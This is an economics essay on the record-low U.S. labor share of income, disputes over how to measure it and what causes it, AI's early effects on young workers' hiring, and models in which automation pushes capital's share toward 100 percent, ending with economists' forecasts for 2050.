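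The Fed's latest household survey, published in October 2026, suggests that incomes became slightly more equal. *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median income rose by 7 percent after inflation while mean income fell by 6 percent. But the blog post *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) points out that the 2022 survey asked about income in 2021, a record year for capital gains. Top incomes were likely to fall from that peak.

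The survey's summary also describes wealth inequality as little changed. Yet the median wealth of the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700, while the median for the tenth with the highest usual incomes rose 31 percent, to about $3.7 million. Losing half their wealth may matter a great deal to the poorest quarter, but they own so little that it barely affects the overall distribution.

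The new survey may lead the Fed to revise its record figure for the top 1 percent. News organizations reported the wealth shares for the second quarter of 2026 before the survey came out, so the Fed had probably projected them from the 2022 survey. The estimates also cannot show how much of the recent rise came from AI. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every wealth group holds the same mix of stocks, so nobody can tell from its data whether the richest own more AI shares.

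Zwick suspects that the growing gap within the top 1 percent comes from current economic shocks rather than a deep change in the economy. The average household in the top 0.1 percent now has 7.7 times as much wealth as one in the rest of the top 1 percent, the highest ratio since the series began in 1989. Stock market booms have widened this gap before. The ratio reached 6.5 in early 1998, fell to about 5 by early 2003 after the dot-com crash, and was back at 6.3 by late 2007. A crash in AI stocks could well narrow the gap again, but the narrowing after the dot-com crash lasted only a few years.

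## The falling labor share and what AI has done to pay so far

A crash in AI stocks could shrink the largest fortunes quickly, but it would not by itself change how workers and owners of capital divide each year's income. Economists long believed this division hardly changed. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1939 that the stability of labor's share was "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor put this stability first on a list of regularities in economic growth. If they were right, AI might enrich owners for a while, but workers would eventually get their usual share back.

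Most economists now agree that labor's share of income in the United States is well below its level of the 1970s and 1980s, but they disagree about why. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, counted more than 12,000 books, articles and papers from the previous decade that mention the decline.

### The American figures

The most widely used labor share series covers businesses outside farming. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put workers' share of these businesses' output at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then reported 52.7 percent for the third quarter.

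In the table below, the figures for 1960 and early 2026 come from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The 1980s average comes from Scheid (2026), the 2000 figure from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and the 2013 and 2020 figures from Grossman and Oberfield.

| Period | Labor share of nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
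| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2013 | about 56% |
| 2020 | about 58% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The bureau revises its estimates, so figures published in different years are only roughly comparable. Still, the fall since 2000 is large. If workers received 63.9 percent of today's output instead of 52.7 percent, their pay would be 21 percent higher.

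Labor's share can fall while pay is rising, because

growth in labor's share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in the prices businesses charge

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2 percent and output per hour by 2.4 percent, so the labor share fell if businesses raised their prices by more than 1.8 percent. Hourly pay rose by 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation. Over the same year, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent.

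### Why the official measures disagree

The Commerce Department's figure is even lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income, and that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which they did.

The two departments count different things. As the socialist news site WSWS (2026) explains, the Labor Department's series covers only businesses and credits the self-employed with wages for their work. The Commerce Department's share covers the whole economy, and its total includes the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Nobody earns a wage from that rent, so including it lowers labor's share.

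Crediting the self-employed with wages can also distort the measured labor share. Michael Elsby and coauthors attributed about a third of the apparent American decline to the Labor Department's method of doing this, combined with a fall in self-employment. Tax rules also encourage some business owners to report their pay as profit. Another study in Grossman and Oberfield's review estimates that this relabeling lowered labor's measured share in the corporate sector by 1.6 percentage points.

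Depreciation matters more as companies buy equipment that wears out or goes out of date quickly. Suppose a company adds 100 in value, pays 60 in wages and needs 10 to replace old equipment. Labor's gross share is 60 percent, and its net share, which is measured after subtracting replacement costs, is 67 percent. If the company then buys computers that need replacing sooner, so that wages fall to 57 and replacement costs rise to 15, labor's gross share falls to 57 percent but its net share is still 67 percent. Matthew Rognlie and Benjamin Bridgman found that labor's net share in the 2010s was within its historical range, although its gross share was not.

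The measured labor share also depends on how statisticians classify spending on software and research. Government statisticians used to treat a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. Since 1999 they have gradually reclassified such spending as investment, which increases measured income without increasing wages. A company with 100 in sales, 60 in wages and 10 in purchased software used to be counted as adding 90 in value, of which labor got 67 percent. Under the new rules it is counted as adding 100, of which labor gets 60 percent.

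Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, concluded that this change explains the entire American decline. They also criticized the assumption, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the Labor Share Declined?* (2019), that all income from investment in intellectual property belongs to capital. For example, a programmer who takes a lower salary in exchange for shares earns part of that income by working. But the working paper *The Decline of the Labor Share is not Explained by the Capitalization* of intellectual property products rejects their conclusion. Grossman and Oberfield state the 2020 finding more mildly, writing that under the old rules labor's share was still rather low but well within the range of the past century.

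Differences in national statistics also distort international comparisons of labor's share. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that it fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide after 1975. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020), in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share*, point out that many countries include housing and self-employed people in their corporate statistics, while the United States leaves out most housing and all the self-employed. After correcting for this, they found that labor's share had held steady or risen in every major advanced economy except the United States and Canada. They think this casts doubt on most technological explanations of the decline.

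All these corrections use data from before the latest fall. In a November 2026 speech, the Federal Reserve's Barr said that measurement explains part of the decline but that a downward trend remains after adjustments, and called the past year's drop particularly steep (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

### The proposed causes

Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed the fall in labor's share to cheaper equipment. They compared countries and found that labor's share fell more where the price of investment goods fell more. From this they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, high enough for cheaper machines to lower labor's share.

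Whether cheaper capital lowers labor's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Suppose labor starts with 65 percent of income and the cost of capital falls by a quarter relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, labor's share drops to about 63 percent. With an elasticity of 0.65, it rises to 67 percent, because companies don't buy enough extra machines to make up for the lower price. Most studies put the elasticity below 1. Equipment also got cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, yet labor's share was stable.

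David Autor and coauthors pointed to "superstar" firms, which sell a great deal with relatively few workers. For example, labor might get 70 percent of the value added at ordinary firms and 50 percent at superstars. If superstars then grow from 20 to 50 percent of total value added, labor's overall share falls from 66 to 60 percent, even though its share at each firm stays the same. Autor and coauthors found that labor's share fell more in industries where a few firms had come to dominate. These industries also had faster productivity growth and more patents, so the leading firms may have grown because they were better than their competitors.

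A study of American factories from 1967 to 2012 found that labor's share rose at the typical factory, while production moved to firms where it was low. But the overall fall came from firms whose labor share dropped as they grew, so the shift of business toward firms with already low labor shares cannot explain it alone.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated how exposed each American local labor market was to industrial robots, using its mix of industries and how heavily the same industries used robots in Europe. Wages and employment fell in the more exposed places relative to the others. Exposure to computers and to capital in general had the opposite association, which supports their view that robots replace workers more directly than older machines did. They had no local data on labor's share. A German study with such data found that labor's share fell in places with more robots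 relative to other places, although total employment did not fall.

Other economists emphasize market power. A company that sets prices further above its costs keeps more of its revenue as profit. Jan De Loecker and coauthors estimated that the average American markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. If nothing else had changed, that would have cut a labor share of 65 percent to 49 percent, a much bigger fall than the one that occurred. Either other forces pushed labor's share up, or the estimate is too high. James Traina counted marketing and management among companies' costs and found a much smaller rise in markups.

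Unions once gave workers some power of their own. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union at the peak in the 1950s, but only 6 percent did by 2019. If union members earn 20 percent more than similar nonunion workers, and nobody else's pay depends on unions, that decline would lower total pay by about 5 percent and labor's share from 65 to just under 62 percent. The true effect could be larger, because employers without unions sometimes raise wages to match union contracts or to keep unions out. Henry Farber and coauthors linked unions to lower inequality using survey data, and also found that labor's share was higher in states with more union members.

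### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield warn that the published explanations, added together, would account for three or four times the actual decline in the labor share.

| Proposed cause | Researchers | How much it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment | Karabarbounis and Neiman | About half of the global fall |
| Automation, measured by productivity growth | Autor and Anna Salomons | About 7 percentage points in 19 countries, 1970–2007 |
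| Industries dominated by fewer firms | Simcha Barkai | Most of the US fall |
| Higher markups | De Loecker and coauthors | The US fall |
| Older workers, who change jobs less and so bargain less well | Andrew Glover and Jacob Short | 59% of the US fall since 1980 |

The last three estimates alone add up to more than twice the American decline, but they may partly describe the same events. Better computers could help large firms grow, which would raise concentration and markups. They could also make it easier to move work abroad, which would weaken unions. A researcher who studies any one of these changes may attribute the whole effect to it. Economists looking for causes of a decline may also have abandoned projects whose results suggested the opposite.

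Comparisons between industries or places are misleading in another way. An industry whose productivity grows faster than average still pays roughly the going wage, so labor's share of its output falls. But if productivity grows everywhere, wages can rise everywhere and restore labor's share. Grossman and Oberfield show that technical progress would produce Autor and Salomons's results even if it left the national labor share unchanged in the long run.

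So economists can't yet say how much of the labor share's decline is due to technology. That makes it hard to predict AI's effect on the labor share by extrapolating from computers and robots.

### What AI has added so far

Roughly 8 of the 11 points that labor's share has lost since 2000 were gone by 2013, and ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. So generative AI can have caused only a small part of the whole decline, though it could account for much of the recent drop.

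Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts even that. He attributes most of the recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting after the pandemic and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Scheid disagrees and attributes both higher productivity and labor's smaller share at least partly to increased adoption of AI.

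Inflation may also explain part of the latest fall. Oil pushed up prices in the spring and summer of 2026, and wages did not keep pace. That kind of fall can reverse once pay catches up. But labor's share slipped in the third quarter even though real hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 1 percent, because output per hour grew faster, at 4.9 percent.

AI could also lower labor's share without eliminating any jobs. If companies that sell AI earn large profits with few employees, their growth lowers the national average, as in Autor's account of superstar firms. Daco thinks AI has so far only increased concentration, and sees no reason for labor's share to stop falling at 50 percent.

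The most direct evidence on AI comes from Europe. A 2025 study by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, cited in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), found that AI development systematically lowers labor's share across European regions. This supports the view that AI favors capital even before it can do most jobs. But comparing regions has the same weakness as comparing industries, because it leaves out any effect on wages across the whole continent. The study also predates the AI agents of 2026, which can do longer tasks without help.

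### Beginners who have jobs and beginners who do not

When people use AI as an assistant, the least skilled often benefit the most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this among customer-support agents. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* reports similar results for lawyers, software engineers and management consultants. Such gains could narrow pay gaps within an occupation. That would be a change from the past 40 years, when by some estimates automation caused 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality.

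But studies of people at work leave out people whom employers never hire. Suppose a call center has to answer 1,000 calls a day. Ten experienced agents answer 60 each and ten beginners answer 40 each. An AI assistant then lets each beginner answer 52 calls but doesn't help the experienced agents. The gap between an experienced agent and a beginner shrinks from 20 calls a day to 8, and the center now needs only eight beginners. Pay might become more equal among the remaining agents, but two beginners would lose their wages. If cheaper service brought in enough extra calls, the center would keep all ten beginners.

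Several studies from 2026 suggest that young people may be losing this kind of job. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed.

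Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests causes other than AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026). A weak economy could produce that pattern, because employers often cut hiring before they lay anyone off. That explains the Stanford gap less well, since a general slowdown should hurt young people in other jobs too. But exposed industries such as software may have had troubles of their own.

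In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr says that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far and may have added jobs, but he sees signs that it is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. If so, the harm may last beyond the first job, because people learn much of what makes them valuable by doing junior work, and a company that stops hiring beginners will later have fewer experienced employees to promote.

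### Whether AI is holding down high pay

Kuznets expected the pay of top earners to grow more slowly than other people's, which would help reduce their share of income. AI might have this effect if it did the work of highly paid professionals. According to Barr, higher-paid workers are much more exposed to generative AI. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

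The same figures could also be a sign of rising inequality. If AI makes lawyers more productive but does little for cleaners, the pay gap between the two occupations may widen even as junior lawyers catch up with senior ones. GovAI thinks this is likely in the near term. So far, none of the evidence shows AI holding down pay at the top, and the young graduates who struggle to find work are mostly not high earners yet.

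Lower pay for professionals would not necessarily reduce the top tenth's share of total income. Suppose the group's share of all wages falls from 30 to 27 percent because AI competes with professionals, while labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 55 percent. If the group still receives 70 percent of capital income, its share of all income stays at about 46 percent. Its extra capital income offsets its lost wages, although some professionals would lose out to people who own more capital.

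### Whether labor's share has recovered without a change in policy

In the clearest recent recovery in the United States, labor's share rose only slightly, from about 56 percent in 2013 to about 58 percent in 2020. No obvious change in labor law explains the rise, and part of it was a spike in the pandemic year. Grossman and Oberfield could not tell in 2022 whether the recovery would last, and the share has since fallen well below its 2013 level.

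Daco points to the 1990s, when a few technology companies were the first to gain from computers, cheaper software then raised productivity across the economy, and wages rose. In early 2000 labor's share was slightly above its 1980s average, but it began to fall soon afterward. So the spread of computers raised wages for a time but did not prevent this decline.

Grossman and Oberfield nevertheless expect labor's share to stabilize. When labor is expensive, companies look for ways to save it. When it is cheap, they have less reason to automate and more reason to find new work for people. Students also stay in school longer when skills pay well, and their skills can make machines more useful. These market responses would help a falling share correct itself. The main evidence for them is that labor's share stayed roughly stable for a century despite great changes in individual industries. But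 during that century workers also won the vote, formed unions and gained legal protection, so politics may partly explain the stability.

Some of the sharpest changes in labor's share followed political upheaval. In France it shifted after the strikes of 1968 won workers new protections, and in Portugal after the revolution of 1974 brought nationalization and new rules for collective bargaining. In the United States, labor's net share rose between 1940 and 1980, a period when unions and wartime wage controls helped reduce inequality.

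No well-documented case shows a large, lasting fall in labor's share reversing without a change in policy. Industrial Britain might be the best candidate, since in Allen's model investment alone restores labor's share. But Crafts's figures suggest that the share never fell much, and by the time it had recovered in Allen's account, many British workers had unions and the vote.

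## What happens to capital's share when machines can replace labor

Labor's share of income could still recover through the market correction Trammell describes, in which investment lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Economists used this argument against Piketty's prediction that wealth would keep concentrating as long as its return exceeded the economy's growth rate. The argument may fail if machines can do workers' jobs.

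### How more capital can lower capital's share

Whether more capital lowers its owners' share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using capital, firms increase the amount of capital per worker by σ percent. The relationship also works in reverse. If capital per worker rises by 1 percent, firms will use all of it only if its return falls by about 1/σ percent relative to wages. With K for capital, L for labor, R for the return on a unit of capital and w for the wage,

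R ÷ w is proportional to (K ÷ L) raised to the power −1/σ

Owners receive R × K in total and workers receive w × L. Multiplying both sides by K ÷ L gives the formula applied earlier to industrial Britain:

capital income ÷ labor income is proportional to (K ÷ L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ

So more capital per worker lowers capital's share when σ is below 1 and raises it when σ is above 1.

Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent, a ratio of 0.67, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital's share to about 6 percent. If σ is 2, the power is 0.5, so the ratio rises to 2.1 and capital's share to about 68 percent. The table also shows how wages and returns change if technology stays the same.

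| σ | Capital's share afterward | Return on each unit of capital | Owners' total income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | Falls by 98% | Falls by 76% | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | Falls by 75% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 68% | Falls by 41% | 5.9 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Wages rise in all three cases. With σ at 2, workers earn almost twice as much as before, even though their share of income falls from 60 to 32 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds, in a model of AI, that more AI capital can raise wages while lowering labor's share, though it lowers that share only if σ is above 1.

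Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. For example, if labor's share drops from 60 to 50 percent while output per worker rises by 30 percent, pay rises by 8 percent. They estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages, and that its decline accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their proof assumes competitive markets. If labor's share falls because firms charge higher markups, workers get a smaller part of the same output.

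### The evidence from past machines

Most estimates put σ below 1. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. In the example above, that range would reduce capital's share from 40 percent to between 4 and 32 percent.

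*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses data on individual factories to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, for American manufacturing. The estimate includes both substitution within each factory and shifts of business between factories that use a lot of capital and factories that use little. It falls between 0.5 and 0.7, with a slight decline since the 1970s. If factory machinery had gradually been turning into a general substitute for workers, σ should have risen.

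Piketty's account requires σ to be above 1. According to Trammell, Piketty's only evidence for this is that in Britain and France, both capital relative to output and capital's share of income were lower in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If σ were below 1, capital's share should have risen when capital was scarce. Rognlie replied that the two moved in opposite directions after correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, and excluding housing.

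Higher rents can raise capital's share of income even when no machine has replaced a worker. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and markups rather than from productive capital.

The direction of invention also suggests that labor has been the scarce input. Suppose a company had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that each did the same job. Making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. But Trammell notes that most innovations have saved labor.

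These estimates are strong evidence that accumulating capital did not, by itself, raise capital's share in the past, so something else must explain the recent fall in labor's share. But σ depends on the technology, and the estimates are based on machines such as looms, trucks and computers that needed people to run them. They can't show what σ would be for machines that run without people.

### Why full automation could end the correction

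Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that Piketty was wrong about the past, for the reasons above, but will probably be right about the future. Once robots and computers can do everything workers do, including building more robots, capital stays useful as more of it accumulates. Capital's share then rises toward 100 percent. They see a global tax on capital as almost the only way to limit inequality.

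In the simplest version, robots and people are interchangeable:

output = A × (K + L)

Here K is the number of robots, each able to do one worker's job, L is the number of workers, and A is the yearly output of one robot or one worker. Capital's share is K ÷ (K + L), which is 50 percent with one robot per worker, 91 percent with ten and 99 percent with a hundred. The wage stays at A however many robots there are, because no employer needs to pay a person more than a robot costs for the same work. Investment still makes the economy richer, but it no longer raises wages.

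This can happen even if some jobs remain, since people might still pay to hear a human pianist. Trammell and Patel need only assume that what each job produces has a machine-made alternative that customers consider a reasonable substitute, so that spending doesn't shift rapidly toward the human version as the machine version gets cheap.

Their theory also implies that the change would be visible in growth rates. If capital could multiply without workers, each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate. The richest economies have instead grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries, which is one of Trammell's reasons for thinking that labor has always been a bottleneck.

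### Whether capital's share would reach 100 percent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labor and will raise capital's share. But he argues that the share can rise from 30 to 70 percent and then stop. It would reach 100 percent only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people have an advantage, or if capital kept growing forever relative to labor.

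People keep adding to the capital stock only while the return on an extra machine covers depreciation plus what savers require for waiting to spend their money. Albrecht puts what savers require at 3 to 5 percent a year.

When σ is 2, capital's eventual share of income depends heavily on the hurdle. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income and a return of 20 percent a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, the return falls toward 8 percent but never reaches it. If the hurdle is 12 percent, capital stops growing once there is nine times as much per worker, and its share settles at 67 percent. If the hurdle is 7 percent, capital keeps accumulating, and its share approaches 100 percent.

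Albrecht thinks AI could greatly raise the return that investors require, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent for them to keep adding machines indefinitely, however many already exist.

That condition is demanding, but obsolescence limits the accumulation of capital less than it seems to. Old chips lose value largely because new ones do more for the same money. A company that spends the same amount on chips every year could therefore own more computing power each year, even if the resale value of its equipment never grew. Albrecht also acknowledges that robots building robots could make capital cheaper, which would make the condition easier to meet. He does not claim to know which effect would be larger.

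Whether capital's share reaches 100 percent may not matter much for inequality. If the top tenth receives 70 percent of capital income, as in the earlier example, its share of all income is 46 percent when capital's share is 40 percent, 62 percent when it is 80 percent, and 70 percent when it is 100 percent. Two-thirds of the increase would therefore happen by the time capital's share reached 80 percent, in an economy that Albrecht would describe as still needing labor.

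### Wages that rise and then collapse

Labor's share of income does not show whether workers are getting poorer. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model both labor's share and wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without the others.

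Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It raises output by letting plentiful machines take over from scarce workers, but it also crowds those workers into fewer remaining tasks. Investment then helps wages, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model,

capital income ÷ labor income = (K ÷ L) raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, times (automated tasks ÷ other tasks) raised to the power 1/σ

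Here σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. The table uses their equations and starting values, with σ at 0.5. Output and wages start at 100.

| Tasks that machines can do | Capital per worker | Output | Wage | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 34% |
| 75% | 4.6 | 127 | 65 | 66% |
| 75% | 9.2 | 189 | 146 | 49% |
| 100% | 9.2 | 239 | 36 | 90% |
| 100% | 92 | 2,176 | 36 | 99% |

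If the share of tasks done by machines rises from 61 to 75 percent and nobody invests in more machines, wages fall by 35 percent even though output rises. If capital doubles over the same period, wages rise by 46 percent. Under full automation, wages fall to 36 percent of their original level and stay there even if capital grows another tenfold.

Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. Labor stops being scarce once the share of tasks that are automated reaches K ÷ (K + L), which is 91 percent if there is ten times as much capital as labor. Beyond that point, the remaining human tasks can't occupy everyone, so some people compete with machines directly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where σ is only 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. The low elasticities that economists have measured therefore do little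 to protect wages if machines keep taking over new tasks.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. In one, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year, wages rise indefinitely and labor's share of income falls slightly. In two others, machines can do every task within 20 years or within five. Wages in the 20-year scenario grow a little at first, then collapse before the 20 years are over. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. In both, labor's share falls toward zero while the economy eventually grows by 18 percent a year.

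In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but some tasks remain very hard to automate. Investment gradually catches up, labor becomes scarce again, and wages start to recover around the ninth year. Markets correct the collapse without a change in policy, but this depends on there being tasks that machines cannot do, and workers would first have to get through several years of very low pay.

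The 18 percent growth rate follows from assuming that capital returns 50 percent a year before depreciation, far above the model's 14 percent hurdle. With Albrecht's 33 percent hurdle, the economy would grow by 8.5 percent a year, and labor's share would still go to zero. If capital returned less than 33 percent, accumulation would stop, as he argues.

But a limit on capital accumulation would not necessarily help workers. Korinek and Suh added to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and gave it a tenth of income. Capital then eventually stops growing, which keeps labor's share above zero, but wages can still be very low. They peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the scenario where they would otherwise have risen forever, because automation continues after investment has slowed.

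The model can't be used to estimate how many people would be poor, because it has a single typical household that both works and owns the capital. If that household lost its wages, it would still receive the profits. In an economy where many families own almost nothing, the same collapse in wages would leave those families without an income.

### A floor and a ceiling for wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about wages but agrees that labor's share goes to zero. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests that live performances, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

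As computing power expands, AI becomes able to do all the bottleneck work. People can still do some of it, and they may have much of the supplementary work to themselves, but nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If the computing needed to do an accountant's work for a year costs $30,000, an accountant can earn at most that much. Labor still has some value when machines are perfect substitutes, contrary to Albrecht's description of it as worthless, because a person who does the work saves scarce computing power.

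Output grows as fast as computing power. Labor's share of output can be no larger than the computing power needed to do all human work, divided by the sum of that amount and the computing power that actually exists. That limit is 50 percent when computers can do as much as all workers combined, and falls to 1 percent when they can do 99 times as much.

Restrepo also proves that wages as a whole would not fall below their level before AGI. To do so, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI, where they could produce things the old way and earn what they used to earn. If the market is efficient, these workers must add at least that much to output by staying in the economy with AI, so their wages there can't be lower.

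The two papers compare AGI with different starting points, which is why this seems to contradict the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh find. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation also equals the wage in an economy where machines do nothing. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with capital that cannot run without them, and they would lose this premium. Restrepo agrees that workers lose such a premium when AI takes over the last task that only they could do.

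The guarantee also covers only the total of all wages, so some groups could lose a lot while others gained. And it assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

How painful the transition is depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can suddenly eliminate human workers' advantage in an occupation. Workers in jobs that AI still can't do may earn large wage premiums for a time, so inequality among workers could rise sharply before most income goes to capital.

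### Whether some task will always need people

Workers would do much better if machines could never do some essential task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made an influential version of this argument in 2019, and Korinek and Suh's slow scenario resembles it. Each year machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, so some are always left. The automated tasks become cheap and take up a smaller share of spending, which offsets the loss of tasks to machines. Growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve, and wages can rise indefinitely.

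*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a simple case. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking over uneven ground, are very hard for machines. Suppose the economy always spends 20 percent of its income on physical work that only people can do. Then labor's share can never fall below 20 percent, and wages eventually grow as fast as output, however cheap cognitive work becomes.

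Workers could fare better than that if physical and mental work are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, a tenfold increase in mental work would raise physical work's share of income from 20 to 71 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase would lower that share to 7 percent.

The weakness of the argument is that companies have a reason to remove a bottleneck. If plumbers become the scarcest resource in a booming economy, their wages rise year after year, and so does the reward for building a robot plumber. Trammell makes this point about any attempt to keep labor necessary through the choice of technology. As long as companies can, at some price, build a machine that replaces the worker, high enough wages will make it profitable to do so.

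A lasting bottleneck is therefore more likely to come from law or taste than from technical difficulty. Society might insist on human judges and priests even if machines could do their work. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing after full automation became possible. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if machines did the work much better, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". If laws protected these jobs instead, the correction would be partly political and would last only as long as the laws.

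### Poor countries without a use for cheap labor

Market forces have also tended to correct inequality between countries. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who each produced little, and could make them much more productive by importing machines and methods from abroad. Trammell cites a 2021 paper in which Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that this catch-up would end if capital could readily replace labor.

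Investors who build factories in poor countries today get low-wage workers in return for the difficulty of building there. Low wages would be no advantage to an automated factory. Each country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital its people already owned, so a country with a tenth as much capital per person as another would have roughly a tenth of the income per person.

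Some countries could still catch up by selling natural resources. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if poor countries owned every mine and oil field, their income from natural resources would probably not exceed 5 percent of the world's income for a long time.

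This would remove one of the few forces that have recently reduced inequality across the world. It also resembles the case in Kuznets's two-sector example where nobody else can join the rich sector, so the gap between the sectors can grow without later shrinking.

### What economists expect by 2050

Economists' forecasts are much less dramatic than the models of full automation. From October 2025 to February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and what would happen to the economy in each case.

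In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can outperform any freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this case a 14 percent chance, while the superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if progress is rapid |
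|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth's share of US wealth | 71.2% (2023) | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% (2025) | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.5% | 3.5% |

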